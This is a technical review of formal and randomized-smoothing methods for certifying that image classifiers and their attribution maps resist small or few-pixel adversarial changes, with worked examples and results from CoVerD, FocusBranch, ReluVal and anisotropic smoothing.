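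The experiments used a small network on 48-by-48 traffic signs. For one no-entry sign, the top 15 cells were certified up to a budget of 0.0009, or about a quarter of a grey level if pixel values run from 0 to 1. On 100 images from each of two classes, attacks typically needed about five times the certified budget to change the selection. Each image took around a minute.

CORGI's budgets, within which the selection is provably stable, were almost always smaller than those for which the researchers could certify the classification itself. For most images, restricting the proof to influential pixels therefore gains nothing at these budgets, because a full certificate was already available.

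CORGI can also prove the weaker property that the original top k cells stay within the top k₂, for some larger k₂. This is useful in deployment because, if the attacker alters only pixels under the clean map's top k cells, a system that certifies the top k₂ cells of the altered image will include all k of those cells. Gu and colleagues found that certified budgets were larger when the gap between the k-th and next scores was large, which suggests choosing k so that the cutoff falls at a large gap, instead of using a round number.

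### Certifying each pixel's place in the map

An overlap of 80% doesn't tell the user which pixels are stable. *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing*, by Anani, Lorenz and colleagues, addresses this by treating the map as a segmentation problem, in which every pixel gets its own label:

1. Choose a percentage K, and label the top K% of a map's pixels 1 and the rest 0.
2. Add random noise to the image 100 times, and compute and label a map for each copy.
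3. Certify a pixel as important if more than 75% of noisy copies would label it 1, or as unimportant if more than 75% would label it 0, using a statistical test on the 100 votes.
4. Leave all other pixels undecided.

The certificate covers every alteration with a Euclidean length below R = σΦ⁻¹(τ), where τ is the required share of votes. With σ = 0.15 and τ = 0.75, R is about 0.10. The researchers also tested radii of 0.17 and 0.22, and used a confidence level of 99.9%. They ran the method on 100 ImageNet photographs with 12 attribution methods and five networks: ResNet-18, ResNet-152, Wide ResNet-50-2, VGG-11 and the transformer ViT-B/16.

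The researchers' main measure is the certified share, the percentage of pixels labelled either important or unimportant. It depended heavily on the attribution method and on whether they computed the map for individual pixels or for the coarse grid of the network's last spatial layer. The table shows the results for ResNet-18.

| Attribution method | Map of the pixels | Map of the last layer |
|---|---|---|
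| Gradient, guided backpropagation | close to 0% | very high, but almost the same pattern for every image |
| Integrated gradients, gradient times input | close to 0% | higher |
| LRP | second highest | higher |
| CAM, Grad-CAM and three relatives | low | high |
| Occlusion | low | high |
| RISE | highest | high |

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) passes the output score backwards through the network and divides it among the inputs at each layer. RISE covers the image with thousands of random masks and scores each pixel by how the network responds when that pixel is visible. Anani and colleagues used 6,000 masks per map, so certifying one photograph with 100 noisy copies takes about 600,000 runs of the network.

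These results are a bad sign for a deployed version of ViTaX, which ranks individual pixel values by the rival's gradient. Anani and colleagues did not test that ranking, but hardly any pixels had a certified label under the most similar gradient methods they tested. So the older finding that gradient maps are fragile still holds for large networks in 2025.

A high certified share isn't enough either, because it includes pixels certified as unimportant. In some tests on the last layer, every pixel in the gradient map was certified as unimportant, so the certified share was 100% but the influential set was empty. Anani and colleagues therefore also built two-by-two grids of photographs and checked whether the certified important pixels fell in the photograph of the class in question. With K at 10%, nearly all of them did for LRP, RISE and occlusion.

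Another test measured the network's confidence after setting the certified important pixels to zero. Among the pixel-level maps, those from LRP and RISE caused the steepest drop. This is good evidence that the network uses the selected pixels, but setting pixels to zero, like occluding them, changes them much more than a small ε allows.

### Combining a certified map with a restricted certificate

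An offline audit can use a certified map to check whether S is reproducible. If a second photograph differs from the first by less than R, every pixel certified as important in the first still has a majority of votes in the second. The theorem guarantees only that the share stays above 50%, so a pixel with 80% support in the first photograph can drop below the 75% threshold in the second. A system that recomputes the selection should therefore keep every pixel with a majority.

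With that rule, a developer can use the clean image to tell which alterations a deployed system would handle. If an attacker changes only certified important pixels, S̃ will include all of them, and a restricted certificate around the altered image will also cover the clean one, provided ε is large enough. If the attacker changes a certified unimportant pixel, S̃ will exclude it, and the certificate won't cover the clean image. The developer can't tell in advance whether S̃ will include undecided pixels.

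The guarantee covers only small alterations. With colour values scaled from 0 to 1, a radius of 0.10 allows about 650 of a photograph's 150,528 values to change by one grey level each. The attack by Trędowicz and colleagues, which changed the top 5% of pixels by up to eight grey levels, could reach a length of about 2.7 on the same measure. Adding more noise would extend the radius but leave more pixels undecided. Requiring a larger majority would also extend it, but with 100 copies and a threshold of 95%, the researchers could certify no pixels.

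A certified map also does not guarantee that the classification is robust. Gu and colleagues note this about CORGI and recommend using the smaller of the certified budgets for the map and the classification. The restricted certificate can provide the classification budget, but only for changes inside S.

### Can a map guarantee the prediction?

In *Towards Robust Saliency Maps*, Le, Gurfinkel and colleagues (2025) define a property called saliency-robustness, which connects the map directly to the decision. A gradient map M has this property for class y if the network assigns y to every image that produces M. They check for saliency-robustness by combining two verifiers, Marabou and CROWN.

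In the two-pixel example, the map of gradient sizes is (0.5, 0) for both the clean and the altered image, although their classes differ. The verifier would therefore reject the property and could return the altered image as a counterexample. When the property holds, an attacker cannot change the class while keeping exactly the same map.

On MNIST and a synthetic dataset, Le and colleagues found the plain gradient "surprisingly effective" at certifying the predicted class. This is more encouraging for using the gradient as an explanation than for using it to select pixels. A map can identify the class trivially. In a linear classifier, for example, the gradient of the predicted class's score is just that class's weights, which are the same for every image assigned to that class. An attacker also only needs to keep the altered pixels out of the top k, not reproduce the whole map.

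*Verifying Explanations for Neural Networks*, a University of Waterloo thesis, develops another use of the idea. The usual box around an image covers a tiny part of the space of all possible images. Describing a region by its explanation, such as which ReLUs are active, lets existing verifiers cover more of that space. The thesis also proposes using verification to compare explanation methods without relying on whether their maps look sensible to people.

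### Forcing altered pixels into the selection

A deployed system needs a guarantee that altered pixels will appear in the new influential set. Wang and Jia provide one for a special kind of classifier, one that hides most of the image at random, classifies what is left, repeats this many times and takes a majority vote. Their method, EnsembleSHAP, scores each part of the image by how often the classifier picks the winning class when that part is visible.

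An attacker can influence only the votes in which an altered patch is visible. If each vote uses 5% of the image, altering one patch can change at most 5% of the votes. To flip the majority, the attacker has to switch many of those votes to the new class, which raises the altered patch's score for that class. Wang and Jia use this to prove that whenever an attack succeeds, at least a certain number of the altered patches must be among the top-scoring ones.

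They tested the guarantee on three sets of photographs, using 10,000 votes per image and selecting the top 5% of patches. The table gives the average share of altered patches that are certain to be selected, along with the classifier's accuracy on clean images.

| Dataset | Clean accuracy | 1 altered patch | 3 altered patches | 5 altered patches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 72% | 90% | 77% | 64% |
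| ImageNette | 94% | 96% | 89% | 84% |
| ImageNet-100 | 70% | 86% | 74% | 63% |

The ImageNette figure means that, for 96% of images, any successful attack on a single patch puts that patch in the selection. Suppose the system then tries to certify the decision while letting the selected patches take any value. The certificate would have to cover the clean image, which the classifier puts in a different class. A sound verifier therefore cannot issue the certificate, and the failure would serve as a warning to the user.

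An average of 84% is not enough for this argument when five patches are altered, because one missed patch puts the clean image outside the box. The guarantee also doesn't cover small changes spread over the whole image, and it applies only to the voting classifier. That classifier needs thousands of network runs for each decision and would be far harder to verify than the single networks in the ViTaX experiments.

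## Can influence guide a proof without leaving any pixel out?

In a restricted certificate, the ranking decides which changes the proof covers. A verifier can instead use influence to decide which cases to check and how to divide the work, without changing the claim it is proving. A poor ranking then makes the proof slower, but it can't leave out a pixel that matters.

Researchers have used influence this way for two kinds of claim, the full certificate and the few-pixel certificate. The few-pixel certificate covers arbitrary changes to any t pixels, so no pixel is excluded, but it doesn't cover slight changes to the whole image at once.

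### Subtracting the largest contributions

A proof can start with a linear lower bound on the margin that holds for every image with at most t changed pixels. A pixel's contribution is the most it can lower this bound by changing within its permitted range. Suppose the bound is 2.0 at the original image and five pixels have contributions of 0.9, 0.7, 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1.

If any two pixels may change, the worst case is changing the first two, which lowers the bound on the margin to 2.0 − 0.9 − 0.7 = 0.4. Every other pair lowers it by less, so this one subtraction proves the decision robust for all ten pairs. If any three may change, the bound falls to 2.0 − 0.9 − 0.7 − 0.5 = −0.1, which leaves the question undecided because the true margin may be higher. The contributions add up because the bound is linear, so the network itself doesn't have to be additive.

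This ranking resembles a gradient-based one, but a gradient describes the margin only at the original image, while these weights come from a function that provably stays below the margin throughout the allowed region. In the earlier flat-gradient example, ranking by gradient selected pixel a, and the restricted certificate succeeded even though changing b alone can flip the decision. The linear lower bound for that margin is 0.2 + 0.5a − 0.8b. With t = 1 it falls to −0.6, so a few-pixel verifier correctly withholds the certificate.

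A proved ranking can still place harmless pixels too high. In the two-pixel network from the first section, x₁ has a contribution of 0.25, although changing x₁ alone doesn't lower the true margin. Such errors make the bound too pessimistic, which can prevent a proof but can't produce a false one.

The verifier also needs a range for every neuron inside the network, and it ranks the pixels separately for each neuron. Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen illustrate this with three inputs between −1 and 1, any two of which may change. One neuron computes 2y₁ − 3y₂ + 7y₃, which is 3.95 at the original input. Changing y₁, y₂ and y₃ can lower this value by at most 1.4, 3 and 11.55, respectively. If all three could change, the neuron's lowest value would be −12, but with only two changes it is −10.6. Such tighter ranges raise the lower bound on the network's output from −1 to 0.05, which proves that the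 output stays positive.

Linear bound methods normally work on convex regions, and the set of images with at most t changed pixels isn't convex. For example, if t is 1, averaging two images that each change a different pixel gives an image with two changed pixels, which is outside the set. Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen worked out the set's convex hull, the smallest convex region that contains it. In the hull, every pixel must stay within its permitted range, and the pixels' changes, each measured as a fraction of the distance to the end of that pixel's range, must add up to at most t. A linear function has the same minimum over the hull as over the original set, so subtracting the t largest contributions gives its exact minimum.

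They also tried dropping the first condition and keeping only the limit on the total. For images with many pixels, the resulting region has almost the same volume as the hull, but its lower bound subtracts t times the largest contribution. In the five-pixel example with t = 2, the bound is 0.2 instead of 0.4. In their tests with more than four changed pixels, this bound did worse than one that let every pixel in the tested set change.

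Even the exact version usually fails when a verifier applies it once to a whole image. Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen tested it on the first 100 test images for each of eight networks, allowing any one pixel to change. On a fully connected MNIST network, it certified 94 of the 97 robust images. On each of three convolutional MNIST networks, it certified between 36 and 57 images, although at least 93 were robust. It certified none on the largest MNIST network or on the three networks for CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST (small greyscale pictures of clothing). Practical few-pixel verifiers therefore divide the problem into smaller ones.

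### Covering every small set with larger blocks

The most direct method is to prove a separate restricted certificate for every set of t pixels. This is impractical because a 28-by-28 image has about 16 billion sets of four pixels. *Boosting Few-Pixel Robustness Verification via Covering Verification Designs* (Shapira, Wiesel and colleagues, 2024) describes an earlier verifier, Calzone, that avoids most of this work, and introduces a faster one called CoVerD.

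Calzone relies on the fact that a certificate on a set of pixels also covers all of its subsets. It certifies larger sets, called blocks, chosen so that every set of t pixels lies inside at least one block. Mathematicians call such a collection a covering design. For seven pixels and t = 2, these seven blocks are enough:

{1,2,4}, {2,3,5}, {3,4,6}, {4,5,7}, {1,5,6}, {2,6,7}, {1,3,7}.

Each of the 21 pairs of pixels appears in one of the seven blocks, so seven proofs replace 21. Each proof is a restricted certificate in which the pixels in one block can take any value. The blocks come from combinatorics, and neither Calzone nor the original CoVerD uses influence scores to choose them.

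Larger blocks mean fewer proofs, but each proof is more likely to fail. Calzone uses sampling to find a good compromise:

1. Test 400 random blocks of each size up to 99 pixels, using a fast verifier based on linear bounds. Record how often it succeeds and how long it takes.
2. Use these measurements to choose the block sizes with the shortest predicted total time.
3. Verify every block. If a proof fails, cover that block with smaller ones and try again.
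4. If a block of only t pixels fails, pass it to an exact solver based on mixed-integer linear programming (MILP).

The exact solver makes Calzone complete, given enough time, but Calzone often failed to finish within five hours when five pixels could change. One reason was that its coverings were unnecessarily large. For five pixels, they averaged 8.4 times as many blocks as the best general lower bound for coverings with equal-sized blocks.

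Projective geometry provides much smaller coverings, but only for certain numbers of points, and 784 isn't one of them. CoVerD starts with a covering for a larger number of points, picks 784 of them at random to represent the pixels, and deletes the others from every block. Any set of t pixels that was inside a block is still inside it after the deletion. Keeping only pixels 1 to 4 in the example above leaves four blocks with at least two pixels, {1,2,4}, {1,3}, {2,3} and {3,4}, which cover all six pairs.

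The blocks now differ in size. Shapira and colleagues prove that the mean and variance of the sizes don't depend on which points are kept, so CoVerD can estimate the running time of a covering without building it. Because the sizes vary, the coverings can have fewer blocks than the lower bound for equal-sized blocks. For five pixels, they had 15% fewer blocks than that bound on average.

In one run on an MNIST digit with t = 4, CoVerD could use a covering of 292,561 blocks averaging 34 pixels or one of 137,561 blocks averaging 41. The fast verifier succeeded on 94% of sampled 34-pixel blocks but only 66% of 41-pixel blocks, so CoVerD selected the covering with more blocks, which it estimated would take 21 minutes instead of 28. The analysis took 23.5 minutes on eight graphics processors and made 659,326 calls to the fast verifier, about one for every 24,000 sets of four pixels, without needing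 the exact solver.

On average, CoVerD verified robust images 2.8 times as fast as Calzone with four changed pixels, and 5.1 times as fast with five. But on one convolutional MNIST network, certifying an image against five changed pixels still took an average of 3.8 million proof attempts.

### Letting only t pixels in a block change

To certify robustness to any four changed pixels, CoVerD verified blocks in which about 34 pixels could change together, which is more than it needed to prove. Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen removed this excess by adding their bound to CoVerD, so that the verifier subtracts only the t largest contributions in each block.

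In the five-pixel example, all five pixels can form one block, with t = 2. The block fails if all five may change, because the bound falls to 2.0 − 2.4 = −0.4, but it passes with a bound of 0.4 if at most two may change. Larger blocks can therefore pass, so fewer blocks are needed.

The tests used CoVerD's hardest benchmarks, with the largest number of changed pixels evaluated for each network. The change made verification of robust images 1.24 to 7.07 times as fast, with a geometric mean of 3.16. These figures leave out images on which the original CoVerD timed out in all three runs, so any of those that the new version solved don't count toward the speedup. The new version was sometimes slower, but only on images that both versions finished within minutes.

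### How FocusBranch narrows the search

In the covering approach, each block must contain all the changed pixels. Deng and colleagues' verifier, FocusBranch, relaxes this requirement. It describes each subproblem, or node, by a focus set of pixels and a level l. At most t − l changed pixels may lie outside the focus set, so if all t changes are used, at least l must be inside it.

At level 0, the changed pixels can be anywhere, so the node covers the whole problem. At level t, they must all be in the focus set, as in the improved CoVerD. To bound a node at level l, FocusBranch subtracts the l largest contributions inside the focus set, then the t − l largest among all the remaining pixels.

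The five-pixel example was undecided for t = 3. The next table splits it into level-1 nodes, each with one pixel as its focus set.

| Focus set | Contributions subtracted | Remaining bound |
|---|---|---|
| None (level 0) | 0.9 + 0.7 + 0.5 | −0.1 |
| First pixel | 0.9 + 0.7 + 0.5 | −0.1 |
| Second pixel | 0.7 + 0.9 + 0.5 | −0.1 |
| Third pixel | 0.5 + 0.9 + 0.7 | −0.1 |
| Fourth pixel | 0.2 + 0.9 + 0.7 | 0.2 |
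| Fifth pixel | 0.1 + 0.9 + 0.7 | 0.3 |

The last two proofs cover nine of the ten possible sets of three pixels, namely those that include the fourth or fifth pixel. Only the set of the three most influential pixels still needs a proof. Using the contributions has focused the remaining work on these three pixels without excluding the others from the guarantee.

When the bound for a node fails, the next step depends on its focus set:

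- If the focus set has more than l pixels, FocusBranch covers it with smaller focus sets at the same level, using a covering design.
- If it has exactly l pixels and l is less than t, FocusBranch adds one pixel in every possible way and raises the level by one. It skips any new set that a successful proof already covers. In the example, it would skip the first and fourth pixels together, because the fourth pixel's node has passed.
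- If it has t pixels at level t, an exact MILP solver checks every combination of values for those pixels.

FocusBranch recomputes the linear bounds for each node. The bounds usually become tighter as the node shrinks, so the last set in the example might pass without the exact solver. The new nodes always cover all of the old one, so the method is sound if the solver is sound, and complete if the solver is also complete. In the experiments, only 7% of successful verifications used the solver.

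A proof at a low level can replace many others. On a 28-by-28 image with t = 5, one successful proof at level 1 for a single pixel settles all 15.5 billion five-pixel sets that contain it. But low-level nodes allow more changes outside the focus set, so their bounds fail more often. FocusBranch first samples nodes at every level to estimate their success rates and running times, then starts at the level with the shortest predicted total time.

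### How much FocusBranch can verify

Deng and colleagues compared FocusBranch with the strongest earlier verifier, CoVerD with the convex-hull bound. They used 100 test images per network, removed misclassified images and those with a known attack of at most five pixels, and allowed half an hour per image on four graphics processors. The five-pixel comparison used only 28-by-28 greyscale images.

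| | Fully connected networks | Convolutional networks |
|---|---|---|
| Test sets | MNIST (6 networks) | MNIST (3), Fashion-MNIST (2) |
| Correctly classified | 598 | 460 |
| No known attack | 421 | 319 |
| Verified by FocusBranch | 367 (87.2%) | 274 (85.9%) |
| Verified by improved CoVerD | 179 (42.5%) | 196 (61.4%) |

The percentages are shares of the images with no known attack. Among all correctly classified images, FocusBranch certified about 60% against five-pixel changes and 30% had a known attack, leaving about 10% undecided. The average time per verified image was 75 seconds for the fully connected networks and 151 seconds for the convolutional ones. With six changed pixels, FocusBranch verified 57% of the images with no known attack, compared with 20% for the improved CoVerD.

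The focus sets explain only part of this lead. FocusBranch also processes nodes in large batches, which the improved CoVerD can't do. Deng and colleagues reran both tools on one processor without batching, mostly with five or six changed pixels. On fully connected networks, FocusBranch still verified 292 instances, compared with 197 for the improved CoVerD, and was 5.5 times as fast on those both tools solved. On convolutional networks, FocusBranch verified 140 and the improved CoVerD 155, so FocusBranch's advantage there came mainly from batching.

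The difference has to do with the structure of convolutional networks, where a neuron in an early layer depends on only a small patch of the image. If even one changed pixel can be anywhere, the bound for that neuron has to cover the case where it is the most influential pixel in the patch. Nodes below level t therefore have loose bounds, and FocusBranch almost always starts at level t. Training may partly explain the fully connected results, since five of the six networks were trained to resist few-pixel changes, which generally makes networks easier to verify.

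The contributions are valid only if the verifier uses each pixel's true range. auto_LiRPA, a software library that can compute few-pixel bounds, reported some images as verified even though Deng and colleagues knew of attacks on them. The underlying method is sound; they traced the problem to code that assumes every input lies between 0 and 1, whereas some of their networks use inputs rescaled to a different range.

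### Splitting the most influential input

Influence can also guide a proof in which every input varies at once. ReluVal, the verifier that Wang, Pei and colleagues (2018), in *Formal Security Analysis of Neural Networks using Symbolic Intervals*, introduced, repeatedly divides the box of allowed inputs. (This is a different group from the ViTaX team.) It works as follows:

1. Bound the network's output over the box. If the bound proves the claim, stop.
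2. Otherwise, test the midpoint of the box. If it violates the claim, report a counterexample.
3. If it doesn't, bound the gradient for each input over the whole box. Multiply the gradient's largest possible size by the width of that input's range.
4. Bisect the input with the highest product, and repeat the process on both halves.

Take two pixel changes a and b, each between −1 and 1, and suppose that

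margin = 1.5 + 0.3a + b − ReLU(2b).

The lowest true margin is 0.2. When a ReLU's input can be positive or negative, ReluVal replaces its output with a fixed range, which is 0 to 2 here. This gives a lower bound of 1.5 − 0.3 − 1 − 2 = −1.8, so the first attempt fails. The gradient is always 0.3 for a and lies between −1 and 1 for b. The input ranges of a and b both have a width of 2, so a scores 0.6 and b scores 2. ReluVal therefore bisects b.

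When b is negative, the ReLU outputs zero and the margin is 1.5 + 0.3a + b. When b is positive, the ReLU outputs 2b and the margin is 1.5 + 0.3a − b. Both are at least 0.2, so two proofs complete the certificate. If a poor ranking put a first, the bounds for the two halves would be −1.8 and −1.5. ReluVal would then have to bisect b in each half, and would need four successful proofs instead of two. The certificate would be exactly the same. (The sloping linear bounds from the first section would prove this example without any splitting.)

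The two halves always make up the original box, so a bad choice can't leave any input out. A bad choice can still make the proof run out of time, which leaves no certificate. Compared with bisecting the inputs in a fixed order, choosing by influence reduced the average depth of splitting by 11% and the running time by up to 96%. A small reduction in depth can save this much time because each additional level can double the number of boxes.

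ReluVal also uses the gradient bounds to avoid some splits. If an input's gradient never changes sign in the box, the output is lowest at one end of that input's range and highest at the other, so ReluVal checks only those two values instead of splitting the input. This reduced the running time by a further 17% on average.

Gradient bounds over the whole box could also extend a restricted certificate to the excluded pixels. Suppose a verifier proves a margin of at least 0.4 when only the pixels in S vary. For each pixel outside S, it then multiplies the budget by the largest size that the margin's gradient with respect to that pixel can reach anywhere in the full box. If these products add up to 0.3, the excluded pixels can lower the margin by at most 0.3, so the margin stays at or above 0.1 and the full certificate holds. With hundreds of excluded pixels, the gradient bounds would have to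 be very tight for this to work.

Wang, Pei and colleagues measured the gains from influence-guided splitting on ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft whose networks have only five inputs. Images are much harder to handle this way because bisecting one pixel of a digit leaves the other 783 ranges as wide as before, and bisecting every pixel once would produce 2^784 boxes. ReluVal still certified 956 of 1,000 MNIST digits when every pixel value could change by up to 1, and 721 when it could change by up to 2, but the share soon dropped towards zero with larger changes. The leading verifiers for images usually split ReLUs instead of pixel ranges.

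### Costs and limits compared with a restricted certificate

ViTaX took about 12 seconds per MNIST digit to find its certificate, which let an average of 121 pixels change by a small amount and covered only one rival class. FocusBranch took one to three minutes on average, using four powerful processors, and covered every rival class and every choice of five pixels. The times come from different networks and machines, and the two certificates cover different threats.

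A five-pixel certificate includes the restricted certificate for every set of up to five pixels, at any budget. For digit-sized images, a verifier can often cover every set this small within minutes, so there is little reason to rely on an attribution map. The few-pixel certificate also suits threats whose location is unknown, such as a camera with up to five faulty pixels. A four-pixel certificate replaces the 729 separate proofs needed to cover every position of a 2-by-2 patch on a digit.

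However, a five-pixel certificate doesn't cover a change of one grey level in each of six pixels, but a restricted certificate on 121 pixels can if all six are in S.

The two approaches can also be combined. The bound of Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen works with any permitted range for each pixel, so a user could limit every pixel to the budget ε or give different pixels different budgets. The verifier would then try to prove that no k pixels can flip the decision by changing within those limits. A user hopes to get this guarantee by certifying the top k pixels of an attribution map, but here it doesn't depend on the map being right. Smaller ranges reduce the contributions, so k could be larger than five. In the five-pixel example, halving every range halves the total contribution from 2.4 to 1.2, so the bound is still 0.8 when all five pixels change. The published experiments on few-pixel verifiers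 let the changed pixels take any value, so they don't show how large k could be in practice.

The FocusBranch experiments also leave open whether few-pixel verification can work on full-sized photographs. Deng and colleagues tested colour images only from CIFAR-10, which are 32 by 32 pixels, and allowed at most three pixels to change. Five of the ten images were correctly classified and had no known attack, and FocusBranch verified four of those five. On their largest network, which had about 35,000 neurons, they also allowed at most three pixels to change, and FocusBranch verified eight of nine digits. A 224-by-224 photograph has about a billion times as many sets of five pixels as an MNIST digit. A restricted certificate, however, can keep the same k for a photograph of any size, although larger photographs usually come with larger networks.

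## Can pixels get unequal budgets instead of being kept or dropped?

A restricted certificate gives each pixel in S the full budget and every other pixel a budget of 0. A certificate can instead give each pixel i its own budget εᵢ between 0 and the full budget, so that it covers every image x′ with |x′ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ εᵢ at every pixel.

In the additive four-pixel example, changing a and b by up to 1 leaves a margin of at least 0.4. The restricted certificate held pixels c and d fixed, but both can also change by anything below 0.4/0.7, or about 0.57, because together they lower the margin by 0.7 for each unit of change.

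After certifying S, a user can run a binary search for the largest budget that all the excluded pixels can share, although each run takes more work than the restricted proof.

### Choosing the budgets by volume

A margin can be divided among pixels in many ways. In *On Certifying Non-uniform Bounds against Adversarial Attacks* (2019), Liu, Tomioka and Cevher look for the division that gives the certified box the largest volume. They maximise the sum of log εᵢ, which also maximises the product of the budgets, and report the geometric mean, (ε₁ε₂…εₙ)^(1/n), so that the result is on the scale of a single budget.

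If the margin is linear, the volume is largest when each pixel's budget can reduce the margin by the same amount. In the four-pixel example, the margin is 2, so that amount is 0.5, and each pixel's budget is 0.5 divided by the size of its slope. The table compares these budgets with other choices. In every row except the first, the margin reaches zero at the values shown, so the budgets have to be slightly smaller.

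| Choice of budgets | a | b | c | d | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted to a and b | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Same, with c and d added | 1 | 1 | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.76 |
| Equal | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| Largest volume | 0.50 | 0.83 | 1.25 | 1.67 | 0.97 |
| Largest volume with no budget below 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 1.00 | 1.33 | 0.93 |

The largest-volume budgets form a reversed attribution map, where the most influential pixel has the smallest budget. They can also reveal pixels that act together. In the version of the example where c and d flip the decision jointly, every single-pixel score ranks these two pixels last, but exact bounds now give them the smallest budgets, about 0.48 for c and 0.52 for d, compared with about 0.83 and 1.38 for the other two pixels.

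For a real network, Liu and colleagues compute linear bounds on the class scores as a function of the budgets and adjust the budgets by gradient descent. They then shrink all the budgets by 1% at a time until the proof succeeds, so the final box is certified but may not be the largest possible. Like ViTaX, their method compares the score ranges of the classes instead of bounding the margin directly, which makes the box smaller than it needs to be.

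The tested networks were fully connected and had three hidden layers. Pixel values ran from −1 to 1, so a budget of 0.01 is slightly more than one grey level. SVHN contains colour photographs of house numbers.

| Dataset | Training | Equal budget | Unequal budgets, geometric mean | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Ordinary | 0.0295 | 0.0349 | 1.18 |
| MNIST | Adversarial | 0.0692 | 0.1678 | 2.43 |
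| Fashion-MNIST | Ordinary | 0.0134 | 0.0141 | 1.05 |
| Fashion-MNIST | Adversarial | 0.0208 | 0.0306 | 1.47 |
| SVHN | Ordinary | 0.0022 | 0.0072 | 3.27 |
| SVHN | Adversarial | 0.0054 | 0.0281 | 5.20 |

Unequal budgets helped most in adversarially trained networks. Liu and colleagues suggest that such networks rely on fewer pixels, so the other pixels' budgets can grow with little downside. In one such network, trained to tell 1s from 7s, the budgets were small along the 7's horizontal stroke and large along the vertical stroke that both digits share. The budgets of an ordinarily trained network looked like noise.

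### Separate budgets for brightening and darkening

A pixel may be harmless when it gets brighter but dangerous when it gets darker. In the four-pixel example, only lowering a pixel reduces the margin, so every pixel could rise as far as its range allows. A symmetric budget doesn't allow this, because it applies the dangerous direction's limit to both directions.

In *Towards Certifying the Asymmetric Robustness for Neural Networks*, Li, Ji and colleagues give each pixel one budget for decreases and another for increases. Their tool, Amoeba, maximises the volume of the resulting box. On a normally trained Fashion-MNIST network, the geometric mean was 1.41 times that of equal budgets and 1.33 times that of unequal but symmetric ones. On a small MNIST network, Amoeba took 1.51 seconds per image, compared with 1.41 for unequal but symmetric budgets and 1.26 for equal ones.

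Neither optimisation problem, as stated, limits the box to valid pixel values, so part of the extra volume may consist of impossible images, such as digits whose background is darker than black.

Li and colleagues also tested whether the pixels with small budgets are the ones useful to an attacker. They ran the Carlini–Wagner attack, which looks for a small change that flips the decision, on a convolutional MNIST network. The unrestricted attack changed 415 pixels on average, and the absolute changes added up to 28.8. When the attack was restricted to pixels with small asymmetric budgets, it changed 57 pixels, the total fell to 19.5, and it still fooled the network on every image. But the largest change to a single pixel rose from 0.58 to 1.11. On MNIST, attacks with a fixed limit per pixel were barely more effective with the same restriction, so the budgets are better evidence about large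 changes to a few pixels than about small changes to many.

The two groups disagree about whether the budgets depend on the image or mainly on the network. Liu and colleagues found that budgets for different MNIST images were nearly proportional to each other, with an average cosine similarity of 0.98 for an ordinary network and above 0.99 for an adversarially trained one. Li and colleagues object that large budgets dominate this measure, while the important differences are among the small ones. They instead used the Wasserstein distance, which measures how much one budget map has to be rearranged to produce another. For their adversarially trained convolutional network, the average distance between budget maps was 0.057, more than the 0.045 they measured between images of different digits. This supports computing budgets separately for each image.

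### Randomised smoothing with unequal noise

These deterministic methods have been shown to work only on small networks. Randomised smoothing, the technique behind some of the certified attribution maps described earlier, also works on large ones. It adds random noise to many copies of an image, classifies each copy and returns the most common class. The certificate applies to this voting classifier, not to the original network. If the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation σ at every pixel, the decision stays the same for every change with a Euclidean length below

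R = σr, where r = ½(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)).

Here p_A and p_B are the vote shares of the top two classes, and Φ is the same function as in the map certificates. With σ = 0.5 and shares of 90% and 10%, R is 0.64. The shares are estimated from a sample, usually of 10,000 or more copies, so the guarantee holds with high confidence rather than with certainty.

Now let each pixel have its own noise level σᵢ. Dividing every pixel's value by its σᵢ turns the noise back into equal noise, so the same theorem applies in the rescaled space. In the original space, it covers every change δ that satisfies

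√( Σ (δᵢ/σᵢ)² ) < r.

This region is an ellipsoid that extends σᵢr along pixel i. *ANCER* (Eiras, Alfarra and colleagues, 2021) derives the result for Gaussian noise and a similar one for uniform noise.

The pixels cannot all change by their full lengths σᵢr at once. If two pixels have lengths of 0.25 and 1, either can change by almost its full length while the other stays fixed, but if both change by 80% of theirs, the sum under the root is 1.28r² and the guarantee no longer applies. When n pixel values change by the same fraction of their lengths, that fraction must be below 1/√n, which is about 22% for 20 selected values and 0.26% for all 150,528 values of a photograph. One ellipsoid therefore contains a restricted certificate for every possible S, with larger budgets for smaller sets.

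### When the noise may depend on the image

The best noise levels differ between images. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Anisotropic Randomized Smoothing* (Hong and Hong, 2022) trains a small network to choose them, along with a fixed offset for each pixel. Certified accuracy is the share of test images that the classifier gets right with at least a given certified radius. At a certified accuracy of 20%, the radius rose from 1.10 to 2.96 on CIFAR-10 and from 1.92 to 3.73 on ImageNet. *Towards Strong Certified Defense with Universal Asymmetric Randomization* (Hong, Kundu and colleagues, 2025) extends the theory to other noise distributions and other measures of change. It reports a certified accuracy of 65% at a radius of 2.25 on CIFAR-10, compared with 23% for the best earlier method.

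The smoothing theorem assumes that the clean and the altered image receive the same noise. If the system chooses noise by looking at the image, an attacker may change the noise too. Súkeník, Kuvshinov and Günnemann (2021), in *Intriguing Properties of Input-dependent Randomized Smoothing*, showed that earlier methods had overlooked this and that their certificates were unjustified. They also calculated that, with a top vote share of 99.9%, no certificate is possible if the altered image's noise level is below 95.3% of the original's on CIFAR-10, or below 99.4% on ImageNet. The limits are this tight because, with thousands of pixel values, the total length of the noise hardly varies at a given noise level, so a worst-case classifier can tell two levels apart by length alone.

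Hong and colleagues compute the noise from the clean image and keep it fixed for every altered version. Their certificate is valid for an offline audit, but a deployed system that receives an altered image can't compute the noise from the clean one. The offsets make this problem worse because, in an extreme case, the network that chooses the noise could detect a cat in the clean image and add a strong cat pattern. The vote would then be very robust as long as the pattern stayed fixed, but an altered image might receive a dog pattern instead. The large reported gains therefore don't establish that a deployed classifier would be equally robust.

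One remedy, used by Eiras and colleagues, is to store each certified region with its noise and reuse that noise for any later image inside the region. Searching the stored regions takes longer as they accumulate, and the results can depend on the order in which images arrive.

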